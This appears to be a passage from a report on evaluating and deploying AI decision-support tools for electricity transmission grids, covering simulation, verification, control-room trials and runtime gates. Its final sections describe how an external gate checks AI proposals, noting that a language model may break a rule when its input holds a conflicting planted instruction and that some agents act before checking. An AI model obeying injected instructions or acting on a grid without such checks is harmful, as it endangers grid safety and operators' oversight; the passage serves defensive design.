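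An agent may learn to exploit errors in its simulator. AI4REALNET therefore allows a fast power flow program for training and a more precise one for evaluation. This should catch actions that work only because of a shortcut in the training simulator, but it can't catch a mistake that both programs share, such as a wrong line limit in the grid data. Kok and colleagues warn more generally that simulated data are usually a simplified version of real data, so methods may do much worse in practice.

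Tjhay and colleagues leave certification thresholds to future work, so a TSO that adopted the protocol would still have to decide how much loss of performance it could accept.

### Testing with real equipment in Idaho

Idaho National Laboratory, which developed the COGNITO self-assessment, also runs Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR), a voluntary programme to find and reduce the risks of AI in grid management (Huffman 2025, *TAIGR*). At a two-day workshop in 2025 with utilities, regulators and researchers, many vendors acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate those risks. The laboratory and industry partners then started AMARANTH, a project on AI safety and resilience funded by the US Department of Energy.

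TAIGR has an unusual asset, a full-scale test grid that operates at up to 138 kilovolts. Testers can use this physical equipment to find faults in the connections between an AI tool, communication links and relays. A power flow program would not represent these faults. But one test grid cannot reproduce how a disturbance spreads across a continent, so these tests complement large simulations.

Huffman's August 2025 account describes aims and facilities but gives no test results. The working groups still had to develop their testing procedures, which also have to attract vendors and grid owners because the programme is voluntary.

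### Proof instead of samples

Every test described so far covers a finite number of cases. Formal verification proves mathematically what a neural network can do for all inputs within a stated range, such as every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values.

Many neural networks consist of simple units that output zero or their own input, whichever is larger. An exact method treats each unit as a switch with two positions and searches the combinations for the worst result. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) introduced this approach to power systems on grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses, and covered N-1 security and one form of stability. The number of combinations can double with each extra unit, so the exact search soon becomes impractical.

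Newer methods calculate upper and lower bounds for each layer in turn. They are much faster, but the bounds can be loose. For example, if an input x lies between −1 and 1, the two units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x) can each reach 1, so adding their separate limits gives a maximum of 2 for a + b. The true maximum is 1, because only one of them can be above zero at a time. Verification software tightens the bounds by splitting the input range into pieces and examining each one.

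Scale makes verification harder for power grids, because a verifier may have to check thousands of line flows at once. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) converts all these checks into extra layers of the neural network, which let the researchers solve them together more than 100 times faster than with a standard commercial solver.

Giraud and colleagues worked with grids of up to 793 buses, the largest among these studies. They also used verification during training, by penalising a neural network for its calculated worst case. The figures below show how far the design that predicts generator settings might exceed a generator's active power limit.

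| Grid | Worst in 5,000 test cases (pu) | Verified bound, ordinary training (pu) | Verified bound, penalised training (pu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 118 buses | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
| 300 buses | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
| 793 buses | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 |

The 5,000 test cases showed no violation on any of the four grids, but the verifier could not rule out violations of hundreds or thousands of megawatts, so the tests did not guarantee that none could occur. The true worst case lies between zero and the verifier's upper bound, and violations that large may not exist. Some of the bounds were loose because each search was stopped after 100 or 300 seconds.

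Software can simply cap excessive generator settings, but not voltages and line flows, which follow from physics. For the design that predicts voltages, penalised training cut the verified worst voltage violation on the 793-bus grid from 53.0 to 0.35 pu. The remaining violation is still 35% of nominal voltage, and Giraud and colleagues accept that it might need to fall further before widespread use. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that no line flow would exceed its limit.

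These guarantees cover only the stated range of loads on one grid layout, and the calculation that the neural networks imitate contains no N-1 condition. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) relaxes one restriction by allowing uncertainty in the electrical properties of the lines as well as in loads and voltages. Its method handles neural networks built for connected data, on grids of 24, 39 and 118 buses. The method still assumes a fixed set of connections, so opening a line would require a new proof.

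National transmission grids often have thousands of buses. For now, formal verification suits a small, well-defined component better than a complete recommendation tool, and most acceptance decisions will still be based on tests of sampled cases.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a tool fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

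(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

If the invented switching tool passed all 600 of its cases, its failure rate on similar cases could still be as high as 0.5%. With only the 35 episodes used by Tjhay and colleagues, the failure rate could be as high as about 8% even after a perfect record.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000 hours, a tool must run for about 30,000 hours (3.4 years) without failing. If it fails once, it needs about 47,000 hours (5.4 years) in total. Both figures assume that the model doesn't change during the test.

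A computer can simulate 30,000 hours of operation in 100 hours if it steps through them in five-minute intervals, making 360,000 decisions at one second each. But the bound then applies to the simulated conditions, and it holds for the real grid only to the extent that the simulated cases represent the conditions the tool will meet.

Independence is the harder assumption, because the grid at 14:05 is almost the same as at 14:00. The 24 weekly scenarios in the Grid2Op competition contain 48,384 five-minute steps. If every step counted as an independent trial, a clean record would put the failure rate below 0.006% per step. Statisticians commonly correct for such clusters with the formula:

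effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

Here m is the number of steps in each week, 2,016, and r measures how alike the outcomes within a week are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If r is only 0.1, the 48,384 steps count as about 239 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1.3%. If r is 1, they count as 24. The invented criterion therefore takes at most one situation per day, and even one a day may be too many during a two-week cold spell.

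Stress testing makes better use of limited time by concentrating on conditions in which failure is more likely. Suppose all failures happen in stressed conditions, which make up 1% of hours. A run of 300 independent stressed hours without a failure puts the failure rate in those conditions below 3/300, or 1%. The rate over all hours is then below 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, a bound that would take 30,000 failure-free hours to establish if testing covered all conditions in their usual proportions.

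Testers who focus on stressed conditions assume that they know how common those conditions are and that ordinary hours are harmless. The second assumption can easily be wrong. Before the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, voltage had risen but was still within its permitted range. It is therefore prudent to test a random sample of ordinary hours too. Testers should also keep the results of a deliberate search for failures out of the 3/n calculation. Such a search can prove that a weakness exists, but it is not a random sample, so finding no failures does not give a failure rate.

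Some of the evidence can be collected after a tool enters operation. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) proposes to keep auditing the tool with AC power flow calculations. The audits support a new bound on N-1 violations for each period, and the bound holds even when conditions differ from those in the offline tests.

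### When many companies use AI

The RAND simulations mentioned earlier, in which performance declined as more operators gained AI, come from the working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025).

The "operators" in the model are power producers, who choose how much to generate, and aggregators, who choose how much demand to serve. They do not include TSOs. Each operator tries to maximise its own payoff, and all of them lose when supply and demand don't match. In each round, one randomly chosen operator may change its choice, unless a communication failure has cut it off. Operators usually choose options with high payoffs but occasionally pick a bad one.

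Tapia and colleagues gave some players AI in four versions, one at a time:

- a view of every possible option, while players without AI could consider only options close to their current choice
- more frequent chances to act
- fewer communication failures
- a stronger tendency to pick the best option.

For each setting, the study ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds, with one to 12 AI users among the producers and the same number among the aggregators.

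Only the first version caused the decline. With few AI users, the total welfare of all players climbed to around −15,000 in the model's units, where zero is roughly the best possible. With more AI users, welfare climbed faster, but in a growing number of runs it then fell to about −4.5 million and stayed there. The paper is inconsistent about whether welfare is already unstable with six AI users of each type, but it is clearly unstable with 10 and 12.

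A player who can choose any option can also make a very large mistake, and the next player may be unable to compensate for it. Players without AI could choose only nearby options, so they made only small mistakes, which others could absorb. Runs that confined AI users to nearby options as well, but left their other advantages in place, settled at about −970,000, which was worse than the best runs but far better than the collapse.

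The "AI" label calls for caution here, because every player in the original version of the game can already consider every option, and when Tapia and colleagues reproduced it, some runs fell to the same low level with no AI in the model. The danger therefore comes from combining wide freedom of action with occasional random errors. A real AI tool might make fewer large errors than the model includes, or it might make the same error at several companies at once, which the model doesn't cover. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, so its numbers can't be used as a forecast for any grid.

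It still identifies a test that most offline programmes lack. TSOs could run their own and their neighbours' tools together on one simulated grid with realistic line limits and automatic disconnections, adding tools step by step. They could also test whether capping the size of each action prevents trouble, as it did in the model. They would need to know which tools their neighbours use. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system. It also recommends sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies can test AI before deployment.

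## Trials in the control room and the decision to release

Offline tests use data prepared in advance. They reveal little about whether live data will reach the tool on time, or whether an operator with half an hour to decide would act on its answer. TSOs learn this from trials during real operations. If they widen a tool's influence in stages, its early mistakes do less harm.

### From shadow running to limited release

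Shadow running, in which nobody acts on the tool's output, exposes practical faults such as missing measurements, late answers and crashes. It also tests demand forecasts fairly, because demand turns out much the same whether or not anyone reads them. Switching proposals are harder to assess because nobody carries them out, so testers have to simulate their effects. In their paper on TenneT's GridOptions, Viebahn and colleagues suggest a good way to do this as a future improvement. They would recalculate each plan afterwards with real-time data and the EMS's own power flow software, because day-ahead data usually contain errors.

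Shadow running is better at finding faulty connections than rare errors of judgement. After 90 days without a dangerous proposal, the system could still make one on up to 3.3% of days, according to the 3/n rule.

Parallel running adds a comparison with current practice. Operators and the tool plan the same day separately, the TSO carries out the operators' plan, and reviewers compare the two plans. A fair comparison is hard to arrange. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) applied an optimiser to 71 past operating days in Germany but could not compare its switching actions with those the TSOs had taken. The TSOs may have had better forecasts as each day went on, and the model left out some of the constraints they faced. A live trial can give operators and the tool the same forecast and deadline, and operators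 should finish their plan before they see the tool's.

In advisory use, the TSO learns which proposals operators accept, change or reject, and why. From this stage on, a bad proposal can cause harm if an operator acts on it. The comparison with current practice also becomes less reliable, because operators who have studied the tool's plans may start to think of similar plans themselves.

Limited release confines the tool to one region, task or group of users. It produces evidence from real use while the possible damage is still small.

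The entries below are illustrative, for a tool that recommends switching actions, and do not come from any operator's rules.

| Stage | What would justify moving on | Who can refuse | What forces a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Answers arrive on time for three months, and recalculation with measured data finds no unsafe proposal | Control room manager, IT security staff | Repeated late or missing answers |
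| Parallel running | Proposals are as safe as the operators' plans and relieve more congestion, on hard days as well as easy ones | Operational planners | An unsafe proposal that passed every automatic check |
| Advisory use | Operators reject bad proposals as reliably as they accept good ones | Any operator for one proposal, the control room manager for the whole tool | A proposal that operators accepted breaks a limit |
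| Limited release | Results hold through several seasons and planned outages | Managers of the next region, neighbouring TSOs whose flows would change | An incident, or a grid change outside the tested conditions |

A step back means returning to an earlier stage, or to the fallback if the fault is serious. Stepping back is practical only while staff can still do the job without the tool.

### GridOptions starts with nine substations

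TenneT built GridOptions under its Control Room of the Future programme, which develops tools when no commercial product exists. The review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) calls it the first decision support tool for switching actions in real TSO control rooms.

The first version, which Viebahn and colleagues described in December 2024, covered only nine controllable substations, in a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where capacity is short and cheap land attracts solar parks. It planned one business day at a time. Operators check the next day's grid in the evening, so they could wait about an hour for an answer. The tool could rearrange connections inside substations, but it could not switch individual lines or change the output of power stations. It could open at most three busbar couplers at once. Busbar couplers are switches that join a substation's busbars, the conductors to which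 its lines connect.

TenneT kept the area small to limit the number of possible layouts, and this also limited the harm a bad plan could do. The voltage level suited a trial too. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a TU Delft thesis that draws on observations in TenneT's control room, Koster (2025) explains that the 110 kV grid offers more scope for switching and less for redispatch than higher voltages do.

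TenneT set two requirements that bear directly on safety. The power flow results that operators see had to come from PowerFactory, the commercial simulator they already used in operations. Developers also had to benchmark new plans against the ones operators already knew. The shared simulator lets operators check the tool's figures themselves, although the check is not fully independent.

The first version uses search and optimisation without machine learning. Its developers list machine learning as a possible way to speed it up. The tool therefore provides good evidence on how to introduce a recommendation tool, but little evidence on models whose behaviour changes with retraining.

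### From every layout to 20–30 plans

GridOptions narrows the choice in six steps:

1. It discards layouts in which a single loss would cut off part of the grid, then runs a DC power flow for the rest in every time step, at N-0 and N-1.
2. It keeps layouts that stay within limits for long stretches of the day.
3. It joins these layouts into plans for the whole day, which TenneT calls strategies.
4. It groups similar plans and picks the best few from each group, which leaves about 20–30.
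5. PowerFactory recalculates those plans with AC power flow, at N-0 and N-1.
6. A dashboard shows the results, and the operator chooses.

Step 3 treats the day as a route through a network of possible grid states. Each move from one time step to the next has a cost:

cost = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄ + w₅c₅

The five c terms stand for line loading at N-0, line loading at N-1, how often the layout changes, how many couplers are open, and how much switching each change needs. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route with the lowest weighted total. The software repeats the search with many random sets of weights w, so some plans have lower line loading and others need less switching.

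AC recalculation at step 5 can reveal a dangerous plan that looked safe in the DC approximation, but it can't recover a good plan that the approximation wrongly ruled out. The search also ignores voltage and dynamic stability, which Viebahn and colleagues list as possible extensions.

The dashboard marks high loadings in yellow or red. Viebahn and colleagues do not describe an automatic block on plans that fail the AC calculation, so the operator has to reject them.

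TenneT has since examined how much a search can miss. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) studied one heavily congested day with 252,094 possible layouts. With all couplers closed, the worst N-1 loading reached 144% of a line's limit. An exact method found plans that kept the worst loading to about 80%, with five layout changes during the day. An evolutionary search, which improves plans by repeated random changes, found none below 100%.

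The study did not compare that evolutionary search with GridOptions, but it shows a limit of benchmarking against operators, because a tool can beat their plans and still miss much better ones. The study used only DC power flow, so its plans would still need AC and stability checks.

### Results at TenneT

Relatively simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. In Viebahn and colleagues' example, switching two substations in the morning removed all but one of the overloads from a day with many congested hours. A 10–20% reduction doesn't always make the grid secure. If a line would carry 115% of its limit after the worst loss, a 10% cut leaves it overloaded at 103.5%, while a 20% cut brings it down to 92%.

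The plans were also significantly better than those operators often consider, but the paper does not show that comparison and leaves the analysis of many congested days to a later article. It does not give the number of trial days, the share of plans that operators rejected or a numerical pass mark for release. It also does not describe any trial as a shadow run.

TenneT limited the first release to a fixed shortlist of plans because the full calculation took too long and operators would have struggled to understand a new set of unfamiliar plans every evening. Developers run steps 1 to 4 offline on many past days, and only the AC calculation and the dashboard run daily. The shortlist changes less often, for example once a month, after developers have evaluated new plans with the operators.

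The monthly review lets people examine each plan on the shortlist without time pressure, and the AC calculation then tests it against the next day's forecast. Faster computers would remove one reason for the shortlist, but TenneT would lose a valuable safeguard if it also dropped the review. Because the shortlist is fixed, it may contain no good plan for an unusual day.

Koster observed eight operators over two half-shifts and reported in October 2025 that the tool was still at an early stage. Operators compared its options with their own judgement. In one incident, a line's loading rose to 110% and then 120%, although the forecast had shown no congestion. The operator tested two switching options in the EMS, but neither was enough to resolve the overload. A day-ahead tool that used the same forecast would have had no overload to solve. A trial should therefore record forecast errors separately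 from errors in the tool's plans, because they need different remedies.

### "Would you switch this topology, and if not why?"

Westerbeck and colleagues put this question to operators at European TSOs for the study mentioned earlier, which they presented at CIGRE in 2026. The researchers work at Elia Group, which owns TSOs in Belgium and Germany, at TenneT and at the German research centre in Jülich. Some of the constraints they drew from the answers are in textbooks, such as N-1 security and safe voltages. Others concern the practical work of running a grid. A proposal should need little switching, avoid moving congestion to another line, and fit the plans of neighbouring grids.

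Much academic work on switching leaves these matters out. The methods studied typically disconnect whole lines, whereas TenneT mostly needs to rearrange substations. They also often optimise for a single moment, ignoring the work of changing the layout again an hour later. A tool can therefore score well on an academic test and still propose plans that no control room would carry out.

Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, list 14 constraints on switching and find that the usual optimisation software can directly include only four. These are current and voltage limits, the same limits on neighbouring grids, keeping the grid connected, and planned outages. The other ten include:

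- **Short-circuit current:** a new layout can raise the fault current above what circuit breakers can interrupt.
- **Switching sequence:** the grid must also be safe at each step between the old layout and the new one.
- **Staff:** even routine switching at TenneT requires coordination with people on site, according to Koster.
- **Restoration:** procedures for restarting the grid after a blackout rely on a familiar layout.
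- **Later plans:** today's switching must not obstruct work that planners have scheduled for tomorrow.

On a simulated 120-bus grid, an optimiser produced a 12-hour plan with 76 switching actions, which Gardner and colleagues did not expect operators to accept. They edited the plan as an operator might, cutting it to 10 actions, and the result was only 0.2% worse by the optimiser's own measure. The example shows that a simpler plan can score almost as well, but it does not show how real operators would judge one, because the researchers made the edits themselves.

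Adding more rules to the software will not cover every operational constraint. *InnOpTEM*, the final report of a German research project, bases its requirements on workshops with planners and control room operators at all four German TSOs. The project could not build in every constraint, partly because some were too complex, so operators still have to check what the software leaves out.

Not every answer from operators should become a fixed rule. A plan that breaches a short-circuit limit should be blocked because the limit is physical. Reluctance to use an unfamiliar layout may fade with experience, and a permanent ban would make the tool less useful. Operators may approve a layout because they haven't noticed its danger, so their approval can't replace the calculations.

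### A trial with 15 minutes to spare

*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes ToOp, a tool that operational planners at two European TSOs were evaluating in May 2026. This evaluation is the closest published case to parallel running, because both TSOs still have a manual stage in which operators find layouts from experience.

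That stage takes about 45 minutes in Germany and should take less than 30 in Belgium, so ToOp has to finish within 15 minutes. Loading the grid data takes seven minutes, start-up and display take two, and five are set aside for the AC check. In Belgium, this leaves operators about 15 minutes to choose a plan and run any extra studies, which they may need because ToOp does not check short-circuit currents or dynamic stability.

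Unlike GridOptions as its developers describe it, ToOp removes plans that fail the AC check before operators see them. On one of the two test grids, only 16.9% of the plans that looked promising under DC power flow passed, so a trial that scored only the DC results would have greatly overrated the tool. About a quarter failed because the AC calculation showed no improvement or more overloaded lines. For many others, the AC calculation found no solution, which Westerbeck and colleagues suspect was often a sign of voltage collapse.

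They measure congestion by adding up the overloads that remain in the worst case for each line:

total overload = sum over all lines of max(0, highest N-1 flow − limit)

On one grid, the best plan cut this total from 1,269 to 160 MW. On the other, the best plan disconnected two lines and made changes at two substations, which cut the total from 2,637 to 905 MW. A simpler plan with only the two disconnections reached 918 MW. The 13 MW difference barely exceeds typical forecast errors, so operators would probably prefer the simpler plan. A trial would therefore be misleading if it counted every departure from the top-scoring plan as an operator's mistake.

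These figures come from a single time step on each grid, and other time steps gave very different results. The definition of a good plan was also unsettled. One TSO required a check on busbar failures, the other did not yet use one, and Westerbeck and colleagues expected the scoring formula to change during the evaluation. Changing the formula is reasonable in an early trial, but a TSO would need to settle on one and rerun the earlier cases with it before using the results to justify release.

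### How far other operators have got

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) runs Great Britain's transmission system. Its October 2025 *Network Topology Optimisation* compared switching tools around the world, using published material and interviews with nine TSOs and six vendors.

It counts 13 TSOs with such tools, which the executive summary calls "partially developed and operational" and a later page calls "live". The more cautious wording fits the other findings better, because current tools remain in test environments or give limited support to control rooms, and no TSO or vendor has a mature tool that is fully embedded in its other systems. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations and advises the operators. This gives a second group a chance to discard a bad proposal, but it takes time.

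Few of the tools connect properly to the EMS or SCADA. GridOptions, for example, was a standalone tool in 2025, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. Most vendors have to build a separate copy of the grid model, which can stop matching the real grid. A tool might then propose routing power through a line that the EMS shows as out of service. But a tool that isn't connected to the EMS or SCADA can't send commands, so separation is arguably safer for a first trial, provided that someone compares the two grid models every day.

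NESO reports that one vendor's tool saved $100 million in congestion costs in North America, and estimates that planning two or three switching actions together could save up to about £75 million a year in Britain.

Its recommended plan introduces the tool in stages:

- **By March 2028:** a first version that uses DC power flow to relieve thermal limits across the whole of Great Britain, with a dedicated support team.
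- **From 2029 to 2035:** an interface that connects to SCADA and the EMS, then an AC solver, then a module for dynamic stability.
- **April 2036:** the complete tool in everyday use.

A separate research branch would run for ten years from April 2026 and pass finished features to the working version. NESO also recommends testing other TSOs' existing tools in its own environment.

TenneT first released its tool in a small area and recalculated every plan with AC power flow. NESO plans to cover the whole country from the start but to use its tool for only one kind of problem. This could bring savings sooner, but the same error could affect more of the grid, which makes a separate AC check essential from the first day. Such checks are already widely available, so NESO need not wait for the AC solver. Its plan sets dates for each stage but does not specify what results the tool must achieve before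 the next stage begins.

### Why PJM stopped tools that tested well

PJM Interconnection operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) are unusually open about projects that were never released.

One model predicted the power that PJM exchanges with neighbouring grids. It performed exceptionally well on some connections, and the team planned to put it into service. But the team members were volunteers with other jobs, and nobody had time to evaluate and maintain the model, so PJM ended the project.

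Another model used outage tickets to predict when new equipment would be switched on. It balanced false alarms and missed cases well, but each company's tickets needed different preparation. PJM decided that the process was too complex for live use and left the decision to people. A third project detected unusual electricity demand as a storm crossed the region, but it gave operators no guidance on what to do, and PJM dropped the project.

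In all three cases, an accuracy test would not reveal the obstacle. A release decision should therefore specify who will maintain the tool and what action its output is meant to support. Walter and colleagues recommend asking at the start whether the company could act on the expected results, and setting checkpoints during each experiment.

PJM has also kept a human check on a method that passed its tests. During a storm in 2022, with 16 transmission outages, it ordered a utility to cut off some customers to prevent cascading failures. Its usual tools deal with one contingency and one limit at a time. Researchers later proposed a method that handles several together and uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits to disconnect. After successful validation, participants in an internal discussion concluded that operators would still have to verify each plan before PJM issued it.

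For the lower-risk task of searching its public manuals and market rules, PJM gave a chatbot to only a subset of staff and tested it for several months. The answers were imperfect but promising. The task was a sensible place to begin because staff could check the original text before relying on an answer.

### Setting the pass mark and the point of retreat

TenneT, Elia Group, NESO and PJM give no numerical pass mark for release in these accounts, though they may have internal ones. Without a published figure, outsiders can't tell whether a tool advanced because it met a standard or because nobody objected.

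Before the trial starts, a TSO could write its own rule for moving from parallel running to advisory use. A hypothetical rule might cover 60 congested days. Each day, the tool would have to answer within 15 minutes and propose nothing that breaks a limit in an AC recalculation with measured data. It would also have to relieve more congestion than the operators' plan on at least 40 of those days. The operational planners could still refuse, but they would have to record a reason, which developers could turn into a constraint or a new test.

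Deciding when to stop using a tool is harder. PJM's weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020, when pandemic restrictions changed how people used electricity. A model trained on earlier years can become unreliable in such conditions. Performance often declines gradually, and Walter and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to know when to retrain a model or switch to a backup. Operators can keep the conventional method running alongside the AI tool and agree in advance on a trigger for switching back, such as two weeks in which the conventional method does better.

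## Automatic checks that can block an AI proposal

An AI tool can pass every test and trial and still make a bad proposal in live operation. The runtime gate is meant to stop that proposal before an operator or a control system acts on it.

### From proposal to decision

The AI tool has to state its proposal in a fixed format, such as the name of a circuit breaker, the action and the time, because software can't reliably check a paragraph of advice. A gate for switching proposals might then work through four steps, which combine features of several published designs:

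1. **Inputs:** it confirms that the equipment exists, that the measurements are recent and complete, and that the state estimator has found a solution.
2. **Permissions:** it confirms that this tool may propose this kind of action, on this equipment, for this user.
3. **Grid limits:** it applies the action to a copy of the current grid model and runs a power flow at N-0 and N-1.
4. **Decision:** it passes the proposal on, rejects it with a reason, or replaces it with the fallback.

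If the power flow finds no solution, the software has counted no violations, and a badly designed gate would treat that as a pass. The control room assistant described by Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* instead reports such a result as unavailable. A gate that required zero violations would block an action that cut an existing overload from 120% to 105% of the limit, so it is better to block only actions that cause new violations or worsen existing ones.

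If any action in a plan with several switching actions fails a check, the gate should reject the whole plan. NESO points out that operators must carry out an optimal set of actions together, because the calculated benefit belongs to the whole set. If the gate removed one action and passed the rest, it would approve a layout that nobody had calculated. The gate should also check the grid after each step of a plan, and repeat the check just before execution in case flows have changed.

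Whether a gate should reject or replace a proposal depends mainly on how much time is available. If it rejects a day-ahead plan, operators can go back to their usual methods. If it blocks a fast automatic controller's action, it needs to substitute another, since doing nothing for ten seconds may itself cause harm. Dai and colleagues recommend defining a grid's fallbacks explicitly, from conservative redispatch to automatic protection and, in extreme cases, controlled disconnection of customers.

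### Four lines and one proposal

Suppose four identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 500 MW, carry a total of 1,400 MW between two substations. An AI tool proposes opening one line, perhaps to relieve congestion elsewhere.

| Situation | Lines in service | Flow on each line | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action, N-0 | 4 | 350 MW | Yes |
| Before the action, N-1 | 3 | 467 MW | Yes |
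| After the action, N-0 | 3 | 467 MW | Yes |
| After the action, N-1 | 2 | 700 MW | No, 40% over |

The N-1 check rejects the proposal because the loss of one more line would overload the remaining two. A gate that checked only the flows immediately after the action would pass the proposal.

The same action would pass at night if the four lines together carried 1,000 MW or less, because two lines could then carry all of it. It would also pass at 1,400 MW if the plan first used redispatch to cut the transfer by 400 MW.

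### When a DC result needs AC confirmation

Citing published studies, NESO reports that DC power flow is typically within 1–2% of the AC result, but that its error can reach about 25%. It also reports that AC power flow takes 18 times as long on a grid the size of Britain's. A TSO would want to measure the error on its own grid.

The error figures show when a DC result is accurate enough to check thermal limits. In the four-line example, DC gives 700 MW after the second loss. Even if the true flow were 25% lower, it would be 525 MW, which is still above the 500 MW limit, so the gate can reject the proposal without an AC calculation. The 467 MW result is below the limit, but the true flow could be as high as 476 MW with a 2% error and 583 MW with a 25% error. To allow for the larger error, a gate could accept a DC result only up to 400 MW on a 500 MW line.

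This suggests using DC to reject clearly bad proposals and AC to confirm any proposal that is about to pass. The extra time is acceptable for a single proposal: if a DC check took two seconds, the AC check would take about 36. The delay is a serious obstacle when a tool searches thousands of layouts, so GridOptions searches with DC and recalculates only its shortlist with AC.

NESO adds that DC errors are systematic when the grid is under stress, because the method assumes voltages close to nominal. The approximation is therefore least reliable when operators most need the gate.

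### What a thermal check misses

A proposal can respect every thermal limit and still be dangerous.

| Problem | Why a thermal check misses it | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage outside its limits | DC power flow holds voltage fixed | AC power flow with voltage limits |
| Instability after a fault | Power flow covers only steady states | Simulation of the seconds after the fault |
| Excessive fault current | Normal flows do not reveal it | Short-circuit calculation |
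| False measurements | The calculation starts from the wrong state | Comparison with independent measurements |
| Wrong grid model | The calculation covers a different grid | Comparison of predicted and measured flows |

NESO found no switching tool that automatically and accurately handles thermal, voltage and stability limits together at scale. For now, TSOs have to check some of these limits with separate studies or engineers' judgement.

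More calculation won't help with the last two problems. Suppose a faulty measurement puts the total flow on the four lines at 950 MW when it is really 1,400 MW. The AI tool uses this measurement and proposes opening a line. The gate uses it too, so it calculates 475 MW on each of the two remaining lines after a further loss, when the true figure is 700 MW, and passes the proposal.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviews earlier work on AI agents for power systems, including several safety gates, and finds no study that corrupted the evidence used by both the agent and its gate. Successful tests of those gates therefore provide little evidence of how they would perform if that shared evidence were corrupted.

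A wrong grid model has a similar effect. Suppose the flow really is 950 MW, but one of the four lines is out for maintenance and the model still shows it in service. The gate calculates that three lines will remain after the action, but only two will, and losing one of them would put all 950 MW on the other. Comparing predicted and measured flows before the action could catch this mistake, because the model predicts 238 MW on each of four lines while meters on the three working lines show 317 MW each. When the two differ that much, the gate should withhold its decision and alert someone.

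### Why the check sits outside the model

A language model instructed never to open a line without approval may comply thousands of times and then violate the rule once, particularly if a document in its input contains a conflicting instruction. A separate program treats the model's output as data and applies the same rule every time. Engineers can test that program by itself, and it stays the same when the vendor retrains or replaces the model.

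*TwinGridShield* (2026) proposes such a gate, independent of the agent's prompt, vendor and model. The gate addresses action blindness, in which an agent produces a correctly formatted command without accounting for its consequences. A check of format and permissions would pass a command that opens a line and cuts off part of the grid, so the gate also runs a DC power flow.

Some agents lack such a gate. *Grid-Agent* (2025) uses several language-model agents to fix limit violations on standard test grids, and one of them tests proposed actions in a sandbox. TwinGridShield classes this as a check by a language model and argues that an environment simulated by a language model can't replace a deterministic power flow. PowerAgent, another system in its comparison, can execute actions but has no explicit runtime gate.

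Many agents run proper simulations, but as one of their own tools. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which changes a simulated grid and then runs a power flow, repeating both steps until no violations remain or it reaches its maximum number of rounds. In one example, the loss of a line causes high voltage at two buses. The agent lowers the generator settings, and the next calculation shows no violations. Making a change before checking it is harmless in a simulator, but on a real grid the check has to come first.

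*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* describes an interface that the French TSO RTE has built to give language models access to the simulator RTE uses for its own studies. The interface uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI tools to data and software. Its 34 functions include changing the grid model, running AC or DC power flows and performing N-1 analysis. It can also export a study as a Python script, so an engineer can rerun the calculation without the AI.

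RTE's researchers call for role-based access control that would keep staff who operate the grid from using the functions planners need to change its structure. In early tests, an agent completed N-1 studies on standard test grids and grids of realistic size, but numerical benchmarks are still to come.

An interface like this lets an agent check its ideas, which should improve its proposals. But the model controls when the N-1 function is called and how the result is described, so the interface isn't a gate. RTE's server also filters and condenses long results so that a language model can process them. A gate should run the calculation itself on every proposal and use the full results.

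### Four rules on a model of the Greek grid

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos provide the most detailed published test of a layer outside the model in a transmission setting. Their assistant answers operators' questions about a digital twin of the Greek grid, a computer model with 35 buses and 46 lines that draws on recorded measurements. The language model chooses among nine analysis tools and fills in their settings. Conventional software does the calculations, and a governance layer between the two enforces four rules:

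- Only tools on an approved list may run.
- No request may exceed a fixed number of steps, normally five.
- No action with side effects may run without an operator's approval.
- Every number given to the operator as a result must come from the conventional software.

For the fourth rule, each result gets a label such as F1, and the language model may refer to results only by their labels. The layer then inserts the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a plain summary of the results instead.

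Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks, from looking up wind output to handling missing data. They ran each task five times with their main model, a small one with 12 billion parameters. It completed 93.7% of the 590 runs and chose the right tool in 96.5% of those that tested tool choice. They also ran each task three times with each of four models (1,416 runs). The models completed between 89.8% and 94.1% of their runs, but all four rules held in every run. The rules also held in all 70 adversarial runs with the main model, although these tests assumed that nobody had tampered with the layer.

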